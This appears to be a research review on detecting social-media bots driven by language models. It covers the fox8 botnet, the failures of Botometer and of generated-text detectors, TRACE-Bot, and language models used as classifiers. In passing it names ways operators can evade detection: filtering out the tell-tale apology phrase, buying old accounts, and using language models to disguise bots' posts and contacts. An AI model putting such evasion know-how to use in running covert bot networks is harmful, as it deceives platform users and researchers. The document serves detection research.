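Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found this group through tweets it had posted by mistake. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a standard apology calling itself an AI language model, and a bot program that doesn't check for the apology will post it as a tweet. They searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 matching tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts weren't bots. In a sample of 100, 76 apparently belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

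Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, which took their articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer therefore selected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three. They concluded that these accounts formed one botnet and named it fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted stolen selfies. On average they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, and they divided their activity fairly evenly between original tweets, replies and retweets.

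Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets that revealed a language model was running the accounts, about one per account. Four-fifths were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet to reply to it.

The search could only find accounts that had made this mistake at least once. If their operators had filtered out the phrase, none of the 1,140 accounts would have been found, so fox8 can't show how common language-model bots were in 2023 or how a careful operator's accounts behave. It also omits some of the bots that did make the mistake. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, as in the sample of 100, there were about 2,200 bots, and fox8 contains about half of them. Yang and Menczer also couldn't establish that ChatGPT had written all of the botnet's tweets.

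### Scores from Botometer and text detectors

Both researchers had helped to develop Botometer, and they tested it on the fox8 accounts. Its recall was close to zero at a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point scale. Its scores for particular kinds of bot did no better.

They pointed out that Botometer was trained on data from before ChatGPT, but language models may not be the main reason it failed. Echeverría and colleagues had trained a classifier on a dozen kinds of bot and still detected fewer than 1% of the Talnts promoters, which used no language model. Botometer might have given a new botnet equally low scores even if a language model hadn't written its text.

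Yang and Menczer then tried two programs designed to detect generated text. GPTZero gave every tweet a near-zero probability of being generated, including the tweets that contained ChatGPT's apology. OpenAI's classifier, which scored text from 0 to 100, gave high scores to the apologies, but its scores for the botnet's other tweets were spread over the whole range.

Averaging the OpenAI scores over each account's tweets seemed to work better. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7, compared with 48.6 for 1,140 human accounts from older bot-detection datasets, and a threshold of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84. But the human averages varied far more than the bots' (a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6). If both groups roughly follow a bell curve, this threshold catches 97% of the bots but also flags 34% of the humans, which gives the same F1.

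The threshold produced many false positives when Yang and Menczer applied it to random Twitter accounts. It flagged 815 (41%) of the 1,986 accounts that had at least one suitable English tweet. They inspected the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave even "thank you" and "amen" more than 60 points.

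### What generated text changes in the six families

Ferrara (2026) predicted in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a review first published in 2023, that detectors that relied on wording would struggle. Later evidence mostly supports this for content features. Botometer, which checks for repetitive wording among other signals, missed nearly all the accounts in the fox8 botnet.

Katyal used accounts from 2017 and 2018 to estimate how much worse detection would be if language models wrote the bots' tweets. A random forest with 12 content features, such as the length of a tweet and its number of links, had an AUC of 0.842. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled those in human tweets, and the AUC fell to 0.785. As a worst case, Katyal replaced the bots' feature values with values drawn from human accounts, which lowered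 the AUC to 0.466. Neither test used a language model. The edits didn't change the bots' vocabulary or phrasing, so a language model could probably lower the AUC more than they did.

There is less evidence about sentiment. The fox8 apologies show that the operator was requesting hostile text, though a few cheerful tweets also gave the bots away. Yang and Menczer warned against treating the large share of hostile requests as typical, because ChatGPT is more likely to refuse them. An operator who can request text in any mood can avoid the constant cheerfulness of an advertising bot. None of Yang and Menczer's tests measured sentiment features separately.

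Generated text doesn't change an account's age or its number of followers. In Katyal's tests, a classifier that used only such account-history features kept its AUC of 0.981 however much the text changed, which was guaranteed because none of its features depended on the text. Real language-model bots can still have different profiles from earlier bots. In Katyal's data the bots were on average nearly three years younger than the humans, but most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so their age would make a classifier trained on that data more likely to label them human. Operators can also buy old accounts, as Katyal acknowledged.

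The evidence on timing is indirect. If a language model only writes the posts and a separate program schedules them, regular gaps between posts should remain unless the operator removes them. Yang and Menczer didn't report the gaps between fox8's tweets. They found that the bots had similar mixes of tweets, replies and retweets, while people's mixes varied much more. They suspected that a single program selected each account's next action at random with fixed probabilities.

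The friends and network feature families depend on an account's contacts, and the fox8 accounts were clearly connected to each other. Each followed an average of 13 others in the botnet, and this number varied much less than real follower counts do. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had tweeted the phrase. But Yang and Menczer had selected the accounts for their shared links, so some coordination was to be expected. Other language-model bots may be less coordinated.

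A program that examines one account at a time could easily miss this pattern. The average fox8 account followed 140 others, about 90% of them outside the botnet. The dense cluster appears only when someone compares many accounts, as group-based methods do. This signal may not last. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that both text-based and graph-based detectors did substantially worse on a simulated botnet with a humanlike network of contacts.

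### TRACE-Bot: a detector built for language-model bots

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, trained a detector specifically on accounts run by language models. It combines three kinds of data:

- **Profile:** GPT-2 converts the account's name, description and other profile text into a list of numbers. The program adds follower counts, settings and other profile data.
- **Order of posts:** The program turns the account's history into digital DNA and measures how well it compresses, as Antenore and her colleagues had done.
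- **Signs of generated text:** Two existing detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score every tweet. The program uses the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores.

The labelled bots came from two datasets. In fox8-23, Yang and Menczer paired their 1,140 bots with 1,140 humans. BotSim-24 has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 genuine users. Wang's team trained and tested a separate model on each dataset, using a random 60% of the accounts for training and 20% for testing. Accuracy was 98.46% on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24.

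The team didn't test TRACE-Bot on bots from a source outside its training data. Every bot in the fox8-23 test came from the same botnet as the training bots. Training on one of the two datasets and testing on the other would have been an obvious check. The team says only that TRACE-Bot's performance on older kinds of bot, other platforms and other languages needs more study.

Its experiments with parts of the data make the high scores look less impressive:

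| Data used | Accuracy, fox8-23 | Accuracy, BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Signs of generated text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order and generated text, without profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute TRACE-Bot's performance to its combination of language and behaviour, but the profile alone did as well on one dataset and better on the other. The 82.2% and 79.5% results do show that a classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise some traces of generation in tweets. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) similarly hypothesises that generated posts have detectable wording patterns and that models trained on real posts will leave fewer of them.

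The profile may be so useful for detection because of how the datasets were built. In Yang and Menczer's fox8-23, the bots share an operator and an interest in cryptocurrency. The humans come from four datasets collected years earlier, so their profile data may differ from the bots' simply because Twitter and its users had changed. In BotSim-24, a simulation produced the bots' profiles, which could also make them distinctive. A classifier can use such differences to separate bots from humans without detecting any sign of a language model.

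This explanation fits a result from Qiao and colleagues, whose random forest used only profile features and was trained on other datasets. It did poorly on Fox-2023, which seems to contain the same accounts as fox8-23. So the profiles contain enough information to separate fox8 from these particular humans, but the rules that worked for earlier bots don't capture it.

TRACE-Bot's published scores imply that it missed three of the 228 bots in the fox8-23 test and wrongly flagged four of the 228 humans. At those error rates, on a platform where 1% of accounts were bots, only about 36% of the accounts it flagged would be bots, even if the bots came from the same botnet as those in the test.

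### Simulated bots, and language models as detectors

Confirmed bots are scarce, so researchers partly rely on simulated ones. *BotVerse* (2026) describes a simulator that uses real Bluesky data to study disinformation and other behaviour without releasing bots on a live network. Researchers know for certain which simulated accounts are bots, which they can't know by looking at real profiles. But simulated bots behave as their designers expect, so a detector's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it would detect real ones.

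The same models can also detect bots. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) described each account's profile data, posts and contacts in words and had three language models classify it as a bot or a human. Training the models further on 1,000 labelled accounts worked much better than only including 16 labelled examples in the prompt. The best system took a majority vote of five trained versions of ChatGPT and was 89.9% accurate on TwiBot-20 and 76.9% accurate on TwiBot-22.

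On TwiBot-20 the best earlier detector in the comparison had 87.6%, so the gain was small. With profile data alone, the trained ChatGPT got 81.2%, about the same as Hays and colleagues' single question about the verified badge. The published figures imply that half of the TwiBot-22 test accounts were bots, so the 76.9% isn't comparable with other studies' scores on that dataset. They also imply that the system flagged roughly a third of the humans as bots. The system's main advantage was that it needed far fewer labels than the earlier detectors, which had trained on about 8,000 accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22.

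Feng and colleagues also had language models disguise bots by changing their posts and contacts, which lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. Detectors built on language models were less affected. However, the team tested altered records of old accounts and didn't run the disguised bots on Twitter.

The models in that study are now old, but a newer test of prompting without further training went no better. *MAG-Bot* (2026) reports pilot runs in which one language model classified 20 accounts with four prompts, with accuracy ranging from 35% to 60%. The best prompt was 56% accurate on 50 accounts. Its precision and recall imply that 36 of those 50 were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been 72% accurate. The samples are far too small to rule out better results from other prompts or models, but the results suggest that a general ability to understand text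 doesn't by itself provide knowledge of what a particular dataset's bots look like.

### Botometer after 2023

Botometer and the fox8 study both depended on Twitter's API, the interface that outside programs use to request data. In 2023 Twitter suspended free API access for researchers. Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or to find new language-model bots.

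Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, used Botometer's own records to measure how often people checked accounts. Excluding bulk requests, checks by the public peaked at 79,621 in January 2023. They then fell as Twitter restricted access, to about 520 a day in June and zero by early July. Between September 2020 and June 2023, Botometer received 251 million requests about 99 million accounts, and 97.5% of the requests came from users who had sent more than 500 in a single day.

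The service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies only past scores. These are still useful for studying old tweets, but they can't reflect anything an account has done since the service stopped collecting data, and accounts opened later have no score. If a spammer bought an old account in 2025, Botometer X could only return a score based on the previous owner's activity.

Researchers still use Botometer in new studies. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, identifies bots with Botometer X and calls it a "well-validated foundation", although people who had checked Botometer's flagged accounts by hand found that most were human. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an account as a bot only if both Botometer and at least one newly trained classifier flag it.

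Requiring Botometer and the other classifier to agree should reduce false positives, but it can't find bots that Botometer misses. If Botometer's recall on a botnet like fox8 is near zero, the combined rule will find almost none of it, however good the other classifier is.

### Retraining, replication and access to X

A classifier for today's bots needs current accounts with current labels. Katyal had neither, so the 2026 study could not measure how well the verified badge still distinguished humans from bots after Twitter began selling verification in late 2022. Almost none of the bots in Katyal's older data had the badge, so a classifier trained on that data would now be less likely to flag a bot whose operator pays for one.

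Replication is also harder, because without API access nobody can rebuild the many older datasets that contain only account numbers and labels. Katyal couldn't compare the new classifier with Botometer, because Botometer needed live data that nobody can now recover for accounts from 2017. Researchers can still rerun a method on datasets that include the profiles and posts, such as fox8-23. This makes it easy to compare programs, but it keeps researchers focused on a few old collections and any peculiarities they have.

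Researchers may gain better access to data in the European Union, whose Digital Services Act includes obligations on transparency and data access for online platforms. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking its rules. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X then had six months to give researchers wider access to public data and make its advertising more transparent, as TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026) reports.

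That puts the deadline in mid-January 2027, so in early December 2026 X still had more than a month to make the changes. The US government has announced that it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

If the new access covers an account's recent posts and other people's posts that mention it, a research team could again compute all six of BotOrNot's families of features. The access might not allow a public service that scores any account for any visitor, as Botometer did.
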